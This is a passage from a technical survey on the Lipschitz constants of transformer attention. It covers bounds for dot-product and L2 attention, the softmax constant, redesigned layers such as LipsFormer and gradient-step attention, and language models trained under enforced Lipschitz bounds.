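Castin and colleagues show that the exponential growth does occur, by finding inputs whose Lipschitz constant grows like R² exp(cR²), with a smaller number c in the exponent than in the upper bound. In these inputs, one token is separate from a tight cluster of about exp(2cR²) others. The scores favour the single token so strongly that each token in the cluster gives it half its attention. Moving the single token therefore changes the outputs of the whole cluster, which contributes a factor of √n = exp(cR²). The even split of attention also keeps the attention weights sensitive to changes in the input, which contributes the factor R². Practical sequences have far fewer tokens than this construction requires, so Castin and colleagues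 recommend the √n bound.

### Masked attention

Language models that generate text use masked attention, in which token i can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This keeps the prediction of a word from depending on the words after it. Masking does not remove the √n growth, since all n tokens can still attend to the first one. Castin and colleagues prove the bound

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

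for this case. As R grows, the local constant again approaches a value of at most ‖V‖√n, except where there are ties.

Token order matters in masked attention, so the many-token limit has to change. Castin and colleagues add a coordinate between 0 and 1 that records each token's position, and they measure the distance between inputs by moving points only to points with the same position. With this distance, the exponential bound is the same as for unmasked attention.

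### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues measured how steep attention is on real text, using extracts from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and a set of news articles. They took ten extracts of each even length from 2 to 100 tokens, recorded the vectors entering a chosen attention layer for each extract, and computed the layer's local Lipschitz constant at those vectors. With 768 coordinates per token, the Jacobian for 100 tokens has almost six billion entries, so they computed its norm by power iteration, without forming the full matrix.

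In tests on BERT with masking, BERT without masking, and a randomly initialized GPT-2, the local Lipschitz constant grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens. Going from 2 tokens to 100 at that rate multiplies the constant by 2.7, whereas √n growth would multiply it by 7.1.

Gradient ascent did poorly at finding inputs where the constant was large, so they then built inputs with one token apart from the rest, as in the lower-bound proof. On these inputs the constant did grow like √n. For BERT, the constructed tokens were about as long as real ones. For the untrained GPT-2, they had to have length 100, compared with 27.7 on real text, and the constant grew more slowly with shorter tokens.

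Pretrained GPT-2 did not follow the n^(1/4) pattern, and its Lipschitz constant could grow faster than √n. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed R. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token, so the typical length of a token vector changed with sequence length. The n^(1/4) rate was observed in particular models on short texts, and may not hold for other models or longer sequences.

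Because the constant depends on n, no single rescaling suits all sequence lengths. Dividing the layer's output by the many-token bound would give a constant of at most one for any length, but Castin and colleagues warn that this would leave the layer with very little expressive power on short sequences. They consider dividing by the √n bound promising for image transformers, which always receive the same number of patches.

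### What normalisation layers do

All these bounds assume a limit R on the length of the tokens. In a transformer, the normalisation layers provide it. The most common type, LayerNorm, acts on each token separately and computes

g ⊙ (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + b,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the token's d coordinates, g and b are trained vectors, and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. In this formula, ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, which many recent language models use, leaves out the mean and the vector b, and rescales each token to length √d before multiplying by g.

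The original transformer normalised tokens after adding the attention output to them, while most later designs normalise them just before attention. Either way, the attention layer receives normalised tokens, so R depends only on g, b and d. For example, an untrained LayerNorm with d = 768 gives every token a length of about √768, or 27.7, the value that Castin and colleagues measured in the untrained GPT-2. For RMSNorm, one can absorb g and the factor √d into Q, K and V and apply the bounds with R = 1.

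But the normalisation layer has its own Lipschitz constant. Two vectors of length 0.001 pointing in opposite directions are 0.002 apart, and rescaling both to length √768 puts them about 55 apart. Without the constant ε, the slope would have no upper limit, because a token can be arbitrarily close to zero (or, for LayerNorm, its coordinates can be arbitrarily close to equal). With ε, the slope of LayerNorm is at most 1/√ε times the largest absolute entry of g. For ε = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, 1/√ε is about 316. A token reaches that slope only if its variance is far below ε, and at a variance of 1 the slope is about 1.

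For a fixed sequence length, normalisation followed by attention therefore has a finite global Lipschitz constant. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses this fact and the √n bound to show that an entire language model is Lipschitz. The resulting constants are far too large to certify anything. With ‖V‖ = 1, ‖A‖R² = 100 and n = 1,024, the √n bound is about 11,000. Multiplying by 316 for LayerNorm gives 3.5 million for one attention layer, and twelve such layers give about 10⁷⁸, before counting the feedforward layers between them.

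### The constant of softmax

Self-attention has no global Lipschitz bound because it multiplies tokens by one another. Softmax is not the cause. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that softmax by itself has a Lipschitz constant of exactly ½ in every p-norm. Many earlier papers used 1, which is valid but twice as large as necessary, and that value is still in use, for example in *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026). One 2022 paper gave ¼, which is too small.

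The upper bound follows from the Jacobian of softmax, which has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in the i-th diagonal position and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere, where p₁ to pₙ are the output probabilities. The absolute values in row i add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most ½. Because the Jacobian is symmetric, its spectral norm is no larger than its largest absolute row sum, and so is also at most ½. A standard inequality extends the result to the other p-norms.

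Softmax comes close to this limit when two entries share nearly all the probability equally. In Nair's example of ten scores, two equal to 0 and eight equal to −20, the measured ratio is 0.49999995. Nair also added small random changes to attention scores from trained language models and found ratios of up to 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B.

A smaller softmax constant tightens bounds that treat softmax as a separate step. It does not change the √n bound, whose proof uses the covariance of the tokens directly.

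### A bound that depends on the attention weights

The √n bound depends only on the number and length of the tokens and on the trained matrices, so it is the same for a sequence in a steep configuration and for one in a flat configuration. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a bound that takes the attention weights at a given input into account. They had also proved, a few months before Nair, that ½ is an upper bound for softmax in the Euclidean norm. Their bound on the local Lipschitz constant of attention is

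‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ s).

P is the n × n matrix of attention weights, X is the matrix whose rows are the tokens, and the norms are spectral norms. The number s is the largest spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian among the n tokens.

They also give a simple estimate of s. If p₁ and p₂ are a token's largest and second-largest attention weights, the slope of softmax for that token is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). The table shows the values for a token that attends to a sequence of 100 tokens.

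| Attention weights | Slope of softmax |
|---|---|
| Equal, 0.01 each | 0.01 |
| 0.5 on each of two tokens | 0.5 |
| 0.99 on one token, the rest equal | 0.01 |

Softmax is therefore steep when a token divides its attention among a few others, and nearly flat when it attends to one token or to all of them equally. On attention weights from ViT-L, a large image transformer, the estimate was on average 3.5% above the true slope. The simpler formula 2p₁(1 − p₁), which follows from Nair's argument when p₁ ≥ ½, was 85% too high.

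The three tokens 0, 10 and −10 show how much the attention weights can matter. The true local Lipschitz constant is about 67. The bound of Yudin and colleagues is 134, and the √n bound with R = 10 is 625.

Yudin and colleagues compared the bounds in ViT-L using 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each split into 196 patches. Averaged over the photographs, their bound was lower than the earlier ones in every head and layer. In the worst case it is weaker, because ‖X‖² can be as large as nR² and the bound can then grow in proportion to n instead of √n. It is lower in practice because s is usually small.

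They also improved the constant in the √n bound, which becomes ‖V‖√n(1 + 2‖A‖R²). This is smaller than the bound stated in Castin and colleagues' theorem. But the proof of that theorem gives a bound with n + 1 that is smaller still for long sequences whenever ‖A‖R² exceeds about 0.45, and ‖A‖R² is far above 0.45 in pretrained BERT.

The formula also shows that concentrated attention is not always safe. When each token attends to only one token, s is close to zero, but ‖P‖ reaches √n if they all attend to the same one, as in the earlier example. Equal weights give ‖P‖ its lowest value, 1, but the layer then returns the same average for every token and cannot distinguish between them.

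Flat attention also slows learning. Yudin and colleagues prove that the gradients for Q and K are bounded by a multiple of s, so they shrink when attention is spread equally over all tokens or concentrated entirely on one. The gradient for V does not contain this factor. Reducing s to make attention less sensitive, as their proposed JaSMin penalty does, may therefore make it harder to train.

Like any local constant, this bound holds at one input and does not by itself certify a ball around it.

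### The bounds compared

The table lists the results for single-head attention. The growth column omits constant factors that depend on V and A.

| Result | Norm or distance | Assumption | Growth in n and R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No global constant (Kim and colleagues) | Any p-norm | None | Unbounded; R² at a zero token |
| General upper bound (Castin and colleagues) | Euclidean | Tokens of length at most R, masked or unmasked | R²√n for large R |
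| Lower bound for the worst input (Castin and colleagues) | Euclidean | V is the identity; n not exponentially large in R² | At least ½√(n − 1) |
| Large-radius limit (Castin and colleagues) | Euclidean | Fixed sequence without ties, scaled up by R | √n, independent of R |
| Many-token bound (Geshkovski and colleagues; masked case by Castin and colleagues) | 2-Wasserstein; for the masked case, a version that preserves positions | Tokens of length at most R | R² exp(CR²), independent of n |
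| Bound from attention weights (Yudin and colleagues) | Euclidean | One given input | √n + nR² at worst, much less if s is small |

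## Attention layers redesigned to have a finite Lipschitz constant

Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because its scores are products of token vectors, which can be arbitrarily large. Several groups have made the constant finite by scoring tokens on their distance, rescaling the scores, or turning attention into a step of gradient descent. Most of the resulting bounds are far too large to certify a prediction, and the best-documented benefit is steadier training.

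### L2 self-attention

The 2021 paper in which Kim and colleagues proved the negative result also proposed a replacement, L2 self-attention. It scores a pair of tokens by the squared distance between the query of one and the key of the other:

sᵢⱼ = −‖Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ‖² / √k.

Softmax turns these scores into attention weights as before, so a token attends mostly to tokens whose keys lie near its query.

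Apart from the factor 1/√k, expanding the square gives 2(Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ) − ‖Qxᵢ‖² − ‖Kxⱼ‖². The middle term is the same for every j, so it cancels in the softmax. L2 attention is therefore dot-product attention with doubled scores and a penalty on keys with large norms. It is only slightly slower, taking 115 seconds per pass through the training data in a five-layer transformer, compared with 110 seconds for dot-product attention.

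The penalty removes the problem shown in the previous section with the tokens 0, r and −r. With dot products, the zero token attends equally to all three tokens however large r is, whereas with L2 attention its weight on each distant token is only exp(−r²) times its weight on itself. The table shows how fast the zero token's output changes as that token moves, with all projection weights set to 1.

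| r | Dot-product attention | L2 attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.00 |

For L2 attention, this derivative peaks at about 1.65, when r is near 1.35.

### Why queries and keys must share their weights

The result in the example depends on using the same weight for queries and keys. If instead Q = 2 and K = 1, and the two tokens are r and 3r, the first token's query is 2r, halfway between the keys r and 3r. The first token therefore splits its attention equally between two tokens that are 2r apart. As the second token moves, the first output changes at the rate ½ − r². This rate is −99.5 for r = 10, and its magnitude grows without bound as r increases.

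Kim and colleagues prove that such ties exist whenever Q and K differ and K has full rank. L2 attention with separate query and key weights therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant either. With Q = K, every token is at distance zero from itself, so no other token can have a higher score, and another token can match it only if Q maps both to the same point.

That exception still matters, because Q usually maps d coordinates to a smaller number k and so sends some directions to zero. Tokens can be arbitrarily far apart along those directions without any effect on their scores. Kim and colleagues therefore multiply the weighted average by A = QᵀQ/√k, which removes the same directions from the output:

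yᵢ = VA(Pᵢ₁x₁ + … + Pᵢₙxₙ).

They expect this to do little harm, since the trained matrix V transforms the result again.

### The bounds for L2 attention

The proof depends on how far away, on average, the tokens are to which a given token attends. Write zⱼ for Qxⱼ divided by the fourth root of k, so that the attention weight Pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²). The quantity to control is

Pᵢ₁‖z₁ − zᵢ‖² + … + Pᵢₙ‖zₙ − zᵢ‖².

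A distant token has a large squared distance but an exponentially small weight, so the sum has a maximum. It occurs when all n − 1 other tokens are equally far from token i, and its value c satisfies

c exp(c + 1) = n − 1.

For n = 1,000, c is about 4.4. It grows slightly more slowly than log n.

This maximum also limits the covariance of the tokens under the attention weights, which is the term that grows without limit in dot-product attention. Token i's own movement contributes at most 2c to the change in its output, and the movement of the other tokens contributes at most another 2c. The remaining term arises because the vectors in the average have themselves moved. Leaving out the norms of the weight matrices, the bounds are

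4c + 1/√k in the maximum norm, and

√(n/k) (4c + 1) in the Euclidean norm.

They grow like log n and √n log n, and neither depends on the length of the tokens. The next table gives their values for a head width k of 64.

| Tokens n | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 74 |
| 10,000 | 26 | 330 |

Suppose Q, K and V all have spectral norm 1 and the 1,000 tokens each have length 27.7, as they do after an untrained LayerNorm with 768 coordinates. Castin and colleagues' √n bound for one head of ordinary attention is then about 10,500. The bound for L2 attention is 74, but its extra matrix A shrinks the output at least eightfold, and correcting for that raises the bound to about 590.

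The norms of the weight matrices can increase the bound much more. In the maximum norm, the norm of a matrix is its largest absolute row sum, which is often far above its spectral norm. For random orthonormal matrices with a model width of 512 and eight heads, the weight norms multiply the maximum-norm bound by more than 10,000 but the Euclidean bound by only √8.

Kim and colleagues tested how tight the maximum-norm bound is by searching for the inputs at which a one-dimensional layer is steepest, with the number of tokens n between 100 and 1,000. The steepest slopes they found were below the bound but grew with n at a very similar rate, which suggests that growth like log n is unavoidable. When they ran the same search on dot-product attention, the slope kept increasing without converging.

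The factor √n in the Euclidean bound may not be necessary. In ordinary attention, it arises when many tokens all attend to one distant token. This cannot happen in L2 attention, because each token attends to itself at least as much as to any other token. A search in the Euclidean norm found slopes that appeared to grow only like log n, but Kim and colleagues warn that the optimisation was difficult and do not settle whether the factor is needed.

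Both bounds also hold for masked attention, as long as every token can attend to itself. One can then replace n with the number of tokens visible to a given token.

### Results on Penn Treebank

Kim and colleagues measured how much these changes hurt performance by training small language models to predict the next character in Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The models had eight heads and a width of 512, and the sentences were up to 288 characters long. Besides ordinary and L2 attention, they tested contractive L2 attention, which divides the layer's output by the bound on its maximum-norm Lipschitz constant, making that constant at most one. Such a layer makes it possible to recover a network's input from its output, as a later section explains.

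The first experiments used the usual learning-rate schedule, which rises during a warm-up period and then falls. Replacing dot products with distances left the loss almost unchanged. Setting Q = K increased it slightly, and widening Q to restore the lost parameters did not help. Dividing by the bound increased the loss noticeably for a given number of layers.

They then trained with a fixed learning rate. The table shows the lowest test loss (the average negative log-likelihood) at any point in training.

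| Layers | Dot product | L2 with Q = K | Contractive L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1.135 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | Failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 14 | Failed | 1.018 | 1.039 |
| 16 | Failed | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | Failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

Dot-product attention did not train beyond 10 layers. Both L2 versions trained stably up to 18 layers, the most that fitted on one GPU. Kim and colleagues traced the difference to inputs with one token at zero and the others spread out. On such inputs, the outputs of a trained dot-product layer had a much wider range than the inputs, while those of a trained L2 layer had about the same range as the inputs.

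The contractive version needed 16 layers to reach a loss of 1.029, about the same as dot-product attention with four layers. It never matched the dot-product model's best loss of 1.017. The bound overestimates the true Lipschitz constant, so dividing by it makes the layer's constant smaller than the required limit of one. Training cannot compensate by enlarging V, because the bound grows in proportion to V.

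L2 attention with Q = K had the lowest loss in the table, 1.008 at 12 layers. The experiment shows that a transformer whose attention layers have finite Lipschitz constants can predict text about as well as an ordinary one at small scale. It does not prove that L2 attention with Q = K is the better layer, because the best models' losses differ by about 0.01 and the fixed learning rate puts dot-product attention at a disadvantage.

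These bounds are too large for certification. With a Euclidean bound of 74 per layer, twelve attention layers with residual connections have a combined bound of about 3 × 10²², even if the weight norms do not increase it. A contractive layer with a residual connection has a constant of at most 2, so sixteen such layers have a combined bound of 65,536 in the maximum norm. A margin of 5 between the two largest logits would give a certified radius of about 0.00004, before counting the feedforward and normalisation layers. Kim and colleagues report no certificates and present the layer as a tool for invertible models and stable training.

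*Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) also uses a distance-based score with a contractive bound. Its purpose is to make image classifiers less overconfident, not to certify their predictions.

### Limiting the size of the scores

Another way to obtain a finite constant is to keep the dot product and rescale it. George Dasoulas, Kevin Scaman and Aladin Virmaux introduced LipschitzNorm in 2021 for graph attention networks, in which each node of a graph attends to its neighbours. LipschitzNorm has no trained parameters and divides the scores by a quantity that grows with the lengths of the input vectors, which prevents long vectors from producing extreme scores.

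The tokens 0, r and −r show why this works. Dividing every score by r² leaves the zero token's attention equally divided, but the attention shifts r² times more slowly as the token moves. The derivative of the token's output is then 1 for every r, instead of (1 + 2r²)/3. Dasoulas and colleagues wanted to stop gradients from exploding in deep graph networks, not to certify predictions, and they reported large improvements with 10 to 30 layers.

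Qi, Wang and colleagues' *LipsFormer* (2023) applies a similar idea to image transformers. As *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes, LipsFormer replaces four parts of the standard design:

- Scaled cosine attention replaces dot-product attention. It rescales queries and keys to length one, so each score is the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by a number τ.
- CenterNorm replaces LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates but does not divide by their standard deviation, the step that makes LayerNorm steep.
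- Weighted residual connections replace x + f(x) with x + αf(x), where α is small.
- Spectral initialization sets the spectral norm of each weight matrix to one at the start of training.

Cosine attention limits how sharply attention can focus. The scores lie between −τ and τ, so one attention weight can be at most exp(2τ) times another. With τ = 1 and 49 tokens, the number in each attention window of the Swin image transformer, no token can receive more than 13% of another's attention. Raising τ to 2 increases the limit to 53%, but it also makes the layer more sensitive to changes in its input. The scores don't depend on the lengths of the queries and keys, so a token cannot attract more attention by having a longer key.

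The values need rescaling too, because if they were far apart, a small shift in attention would change the output a lot. Rescaling a vector to length one is also very sensitive near zero, where a small change in the vector can greatly change the result, as in LayerNorm.

CenterNorm avoids this steepness because subtracting the mean never lengthens a vector, but it does not keep token lengths fixed from layer to layer. The weights on the residual connections limit how fast the Lipschitz bound grows with depth. If each of 24 blocks has a constant of 1, ordinary residual connections give a bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Multiplying each block's output by α = 1/24 reduces the bound to (1 + 1/24)²⁴, which is less than 2.7.

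On ImageNet, a LipsFormer version of Swin-Tiny reached 82.7% accuracy after 300 passes through the data, compared with 81.3% for the original network. A LipsFormer version of CSwin-Tiny with 24 million parameters reached 83.5%, compared with 82.7% for the original. Both LipsFormer models trained without a warm-up period, so in these tests the redesign improved stability without reducing accuracy.

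However, LipsFormer does not constrain its weights during training. Spectral initialization controls their norms only at the start, and the Lipschitz bound rises as the norms grow. The constant is finite for any given set of weights, but nothing keeps it below a chosen value. Its accuracies therefore do not show what a transformer can achieve under a fixed Lipschitz limit, and they are not certified accuracies.

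### Attention as a gradient step

The convex potential layers described earlier keep a residual connection and still have a constant of at most one, because each layer takes a small enough step downhill on a convex function. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, apply the same principle to attention. They separate the token being updated, called the query token x, from the context, the tokens y₁ to yₙ that it attends to. Their layer is

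x − η(P₁Ay₁ + … + PₙAyₙ),

where the attention weights Pⱼ are proportional to exp(x·Ayⱼ) and η is the step size. This is a gradient step on

log(exp(x·Ay₁) + … + exp(x·Ayₙ)),

which is a convex function of x. The matrix A both determines the scores and transforms the values, so the layer has no separate value matrix.

If the context stays fixed, the Jacobian with respect to the query token x is I − ηC, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ayⱼ under the attention weights. The eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and M², where M is the greatest length a vector Ayⱼ can have. For η between 0 and 2/M², the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x. The upper limit on η does not depend on the number of tokens.

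This guarantee restricts the layer's updates in two ways. First, each step lowers the scores that produced the attention weights. With A = I, for example, a token moves away from the similar tokens it attends to most. Second, the condition on η creates a trade-off between sharp attention and large updates. A token can move by at most ηM, which is at most 2/M. If all tokens have length at most R, no score can exceed RM, so a layer whose scores reach 10 has M of at least 10/R and can move a token by at most R/5.

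The guarantee is weaker for changes to the context. Furuya and colleagues measure these changes with the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the context tokens must move to turn one context into another. They prove that the layer's Lipschitz constant is also finite in this distance, but their upper bound on it grows exponentially with ‖A‖R². With ‖A‖ = 1 and the largest step that the condition guarantees to be safe, the bound is about 140 for R = 1 and 18 million for R = 2.

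In self-attention, every token is both a query and part of the context, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole layer is not 1. If C′ is the Lipschitz constant with respect to the context, the Euclidean constant for the whole sequence is at most 1 + C′. This bound doesn't depend on sequence length, but it is too large for certification when the token vectors have realistic norms. A useful certificate is possible only for changes to the query token with the context held fixed.

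As Furuya and colleagues describe it, an anonymous paper under review in 2026, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, also derives attention from convex gradient flows but uses proximal maps instead of explicit steps. For a convex function g, the proximal map sends x to the point z that minimises

g(z) + ½‖z − x‖².

A proximal map is 1-Lipschitz for every convex g, so the step size does not have to be limited. For g(z) = 5z², a gradient step with η = 1 sends x to −9x and expands distances ninefold, while the proximal map sends x to x/11. However, each layer has to solve a minimisation problem unless there is a closed-form solution. A bound of one for the whole layer, as claimed in the title, would be small enough for certification, but certified accuracy would also depend on the margins the network can learn.

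### What Lipschitz transformers can represent

Furuya and colleagues also prove that transformers under their restrictions can approximate any function that has a single numerical output, is 1-Lipschitz in the query token, and is C-Lipschitz in the context, for a chosen constant C. For any permitted error, some network of gradient-step attention and convex potential layers approximates the function to within that error and meets the same two Lipschitz limits. The same network works for contexts of any length, because the proof treats the context as a distribution of points.

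The proof extends the restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem that Anil and colleagues used for feedforward networks, so, like theirs, it must construct maxima and minima and separate any two inputs.

The proof forms a maximum by running two networks in parallel. A single attention layer generally cannot replace two parallel ones, because it has only one softmax. Two successive layers can, if each updates only its own half of the coordinates.

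The proof separates two contexts using a 1-Lipschitz function whose averages over the two contexts differ by almost the Wasserstein distance between them. Convex potential layers compute this function for every token. An attention layer then averages the results and stores the average in a spare coordinate. Setting A so that all scores are zero makes the attention weights equal.

The theorem has several restrictions:

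- All tokens lie in a closed and bounded set.
- The output is a single number. The proof uses maxima and minima, which have no natural counterpart for vectors, so it does not cover a classifier with one logit per class.
- The width and depth can be as large as necessary, and the theorem does not say how large.
- The linear maps at the start and end of the network have no individual norm limits. Only the complete function must meet the Lipschitz limits.

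Because of the last restriction, the product bound for such a network may be far above its true Lipschitz constant. The safe step size also depends on where the tokens can lie at each layer, which Furuya and colleagues acknowledge is hard to estimate. They report no experiments, so it is unknown whether training can find the networks that the theorem proves exist.

### Designs intended for certification

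A few projects have aimed for certificates from the start. In *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) make all the linear maps in attention orthogonal. They also bound the softmax part with a weighted sum over its entries, because orthogonal weights alone would not make the constant finite. On language tasks, they reported better results than earlier methods for certifying transformers.

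Gupta and Verma's *CertViT* starts from a pretrained image transformer. Earlier Lipschitz methods trained networks from scratch and, according to the paper, handled only networks with fewer than 6 million parameters, while vision transformers have 5 million to 660 million. CertViT alternates between a step that lowers the network's Lipschitz bound and a projection that aims to preserve the accuracy of the pretrained weights.

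*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) identifies large inputs and high-dimensional attention modules as the main obstacles to tight bounds. It certifies a version of ShiftViT, an image network that keeps a transformer's general layout but replaces attention with channel shifts like those in LipNeXt.

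## Language models trained under an enforced Lipschitz bound

LipsFormer controls its weight norms only at the start of training, whereas *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) limits weight norms after every training step. This makes it possible to choose a Lipschitz bound for a whole transformer in advance. With a bound of 10, a language model with 145 million parameters predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

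### A transformer made of Lipschitz parts

Newhouse and colleagues measure a token by its RMS norm, which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. They define the distance between two sequences as the largest RMS norm of the difference at any position. This avoids the factor √n in the Euclidean bounds for attention. The matching norm for a weight matrix, called the "weight norm" below, is its spectral norm times √(inputs/outputs). For a square matrix, this equals the spectral norm.

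The models differ from a standard transformer in four ways. The first concerns residual connections, 24 of which can multiply the bound by 2²⁴ even if every block is 1-Lipschitz. The constrained models replace x + g(x) with a weighted average:

(1 − α)x + αg(x), with α = 1/24.

If g has Lipschitz constant K, the residual connection (1 − α)x + αg(x) has a constant of at most 1 + α(K − 1). When K = 1, the bound stays at 1 however many connections there are, but when K = 25 and α = 1/24, each connection doubles it.

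The second change is to divide attention scores by the head width k instead of √k, which the literature calls 1/d scaling. The original transformer divides by √k because the dot product of two random vectors with coordinates of variance 1 is typically about √k. Trained queries and keys may be better aligned than random vectors. The dot product of two vectors with RMS norm 1 can be as large as k, so dividing by k keeps every score between −1 and 1. Both changes come from *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

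With the new scaling, the Lipschitz constant of attention as a function of its queries q, keys k and values v is at most

max(1, ‖v‖ max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where each norm is the largest RMS norm of any token. To prove this, one splits the change in the output into two parts. Changes in the values pass through a weighted average, which cannot enlarge them. Changes in the queries and keys alter the scores by at most ‖Δq‖‖k‖ + ‖q‖‖Δk‖. The absolute changes in one token's attention weights add up to no more than that, and the weights multiply values of size at most ‖v‖. If all queries, keys and values have norm at most 1, the bound is 1. But the same token vectors feed all three inputs, so a change in the tokens counts three times, and Newhouse and colleagues divide the layer's output by 3 to compensate.

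Scores limited to this range make attention nearly uniform, as in LipsFormer's cosine attention with τ = 1. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, no attention weight can exceed 0.7%. Larger query and key weights allow sharper attention but raise the Lipschitz bound.

The third change removes every normalisation layer, because normalisation is very steep near zero. Large and colleagues had kept these layers, which hold the activations at norm 1 and so give a bound that does not grow with depth. The fourth change replaces the activation function in the feedforward blocks. The baseline uses the square of ReLU, whose slope has no upper limit. Newhouse and colleagues instead use GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, divided by its maximum slope of 1.1289.

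### Computing the bound for the whole model

The Lipschitz bound for attention depends on the size of its inputs, which a network without normalisation layers does not reset. Calculating the bound for the whole network therefore takes two passes through the layers. The first finds the largest possible activation at each layer, and the second multiplies the layers' Lipschitz bounds together.

The first pass tracks r, the largest RMS norm a token can have before each block. Token vectors start with norm at most 1, because training rescales them after each step. A feedforward block can multiply r by at most the product of its two weight norms, divided by 1.1289. An attention block can multiply r by at most a third of the product of its value and output weight norms. After the residual connection, the new r is the weighted average of the old r and the bound on the block's output norm, with weights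 1 − α and α.

In the second pass, let L be the bound up to a given block and K the bound for the block itself. After the residual connection, the bound is

(1 − α)L + αLK.

For a feedforward block, K is the product of the weight norms. The published formula also divides this by 1.1289, which counts the GeLU rescaling twice, but over twelve blocks the correction is at most a factor of about 4. For attention, if every weight norm equals w, then queries, keys and values have norm at most wr, and K is w² max(1, w²r²).

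The next table applies this recipe to 12 attention blocks and 12 feedforward blocks, leaving out the final layer that produces the logits.

| Weight norms w | Largest possible activation | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 million |
| 16 | 10²⁰ | About 10²⁷⁵ |

The published bound for w = 16 is 10²⁶⁴, and it also depends on the scale factors chosen for the attention scores and the logits. The bound rises this steeply because larger weights allow larger activations, and attention's bound grows with the square of the activation size. If all activations were held at norm 1, the recipe would give about 10⁵⁴ for w = 16. The other 210 or so orders of magnitude come from the possible growth of the activations.

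### Why the optimiser matters

The optimiser affects how large the weights become. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, adjusts the step for each weight separately, so most entries of an update are about as large as the learning rate η. If all entries of a 1,000 × 1,000 update equal η, the update has a spectral norm of 1,000η, so a single step can change the layer's Lipschitz constant by far more than η.

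Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, takes the running average of a weight matrix's gradients, sets all its singular values to one, and multiplies the result by the learning rate η. It sets the singular values approximately, using a short iteration of matrix products similar to Björck's algorithm. Each update therefore has a spectral norm of about η, whatever the size of the gradient.

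This turns ordinary weight decay into a limit on the weight norm. Weight decay with strength λ multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, before the optimiser adds its update. If the matrix has norm s before the step, its norm afterwards is at most

(1 − λη)s + η = s + η(1 − λs).

When s = 1/λ, the last term is zero and the norm cannot grow. A norm above 1/λ must shrink, and one below it cannot pass 1/λ in a single step. With λ = 0.1, a norm that starts below 10 never exceeds 10. The same argument for AdamW, with the 1,000 × 1,000 update above, gives a much weaker limit of 10,000. Muon's iteration is inexact, and the version that Newhouse and colleagues use can leave singular values as large as 1.145 in the update, which raises the limit by up to 15%.

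Newhouse and colleagues trained 1,610 small networks on CIFAR-10 using AdamW or Muon with various constraints. With Muon, both weight decay and spectral normalisation reached the same performance as with AdamW, but at a lower Lipschitz bound.

### Capping the singular values

Spectral normalisation weakens small singular values along with large ones, whereas a cap would lower only the values above the limit. Computing an exact cap requires a singular value decomposition, which is slow on GPUs. Spectral soft cap approximates it with two cubic polynomials:

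p₁(x) = x − αx³, followed by p₂(x) = x + αx³.

The small positive number α sets the strength of the cap. Replacing W with W − αWWᵀW applies p₁ to every singular value and leaves the singular directions unchanged. p₂ works in the same way. The table shows the effect for α = 0.1.

| Singular value | After p₁ | After p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.373 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.4875 | 0.4991 |
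| 0.1 | 0.0999 | 0.0999997 |

The cubic terms of the two polynomials cancel, and the largest remaining correction is −3α²x⁵, which is negligible when the singular value x is small.

The method sets α so that the cap exactly cancels the largest increase in a singular value that one training step can cause. With a limit of 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay, a step can raise a singular value from 1 to 1.01, and α = 0.058 brings it back to 1. As the learning rate falls towards zero, so does α, which keeps the cap from shrinking the weights much at the end of training. The cap can still shrink them slightly, because α is set for updates in the worst direction. A related method, spectral hard cap, computes the exact cap using the same operation that Muon uses to set singular values to one, although that operation is approximate in practice.

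Newhouse and colleagues compared seven constraint methods when training with Muon on CIFAR-10. Only spectral normalisation, soft cap and hard cap came within one percentage point of Muon's accuracy with ordinary weight decay, and they did so with lower Lipschitz bounds.

### Small models

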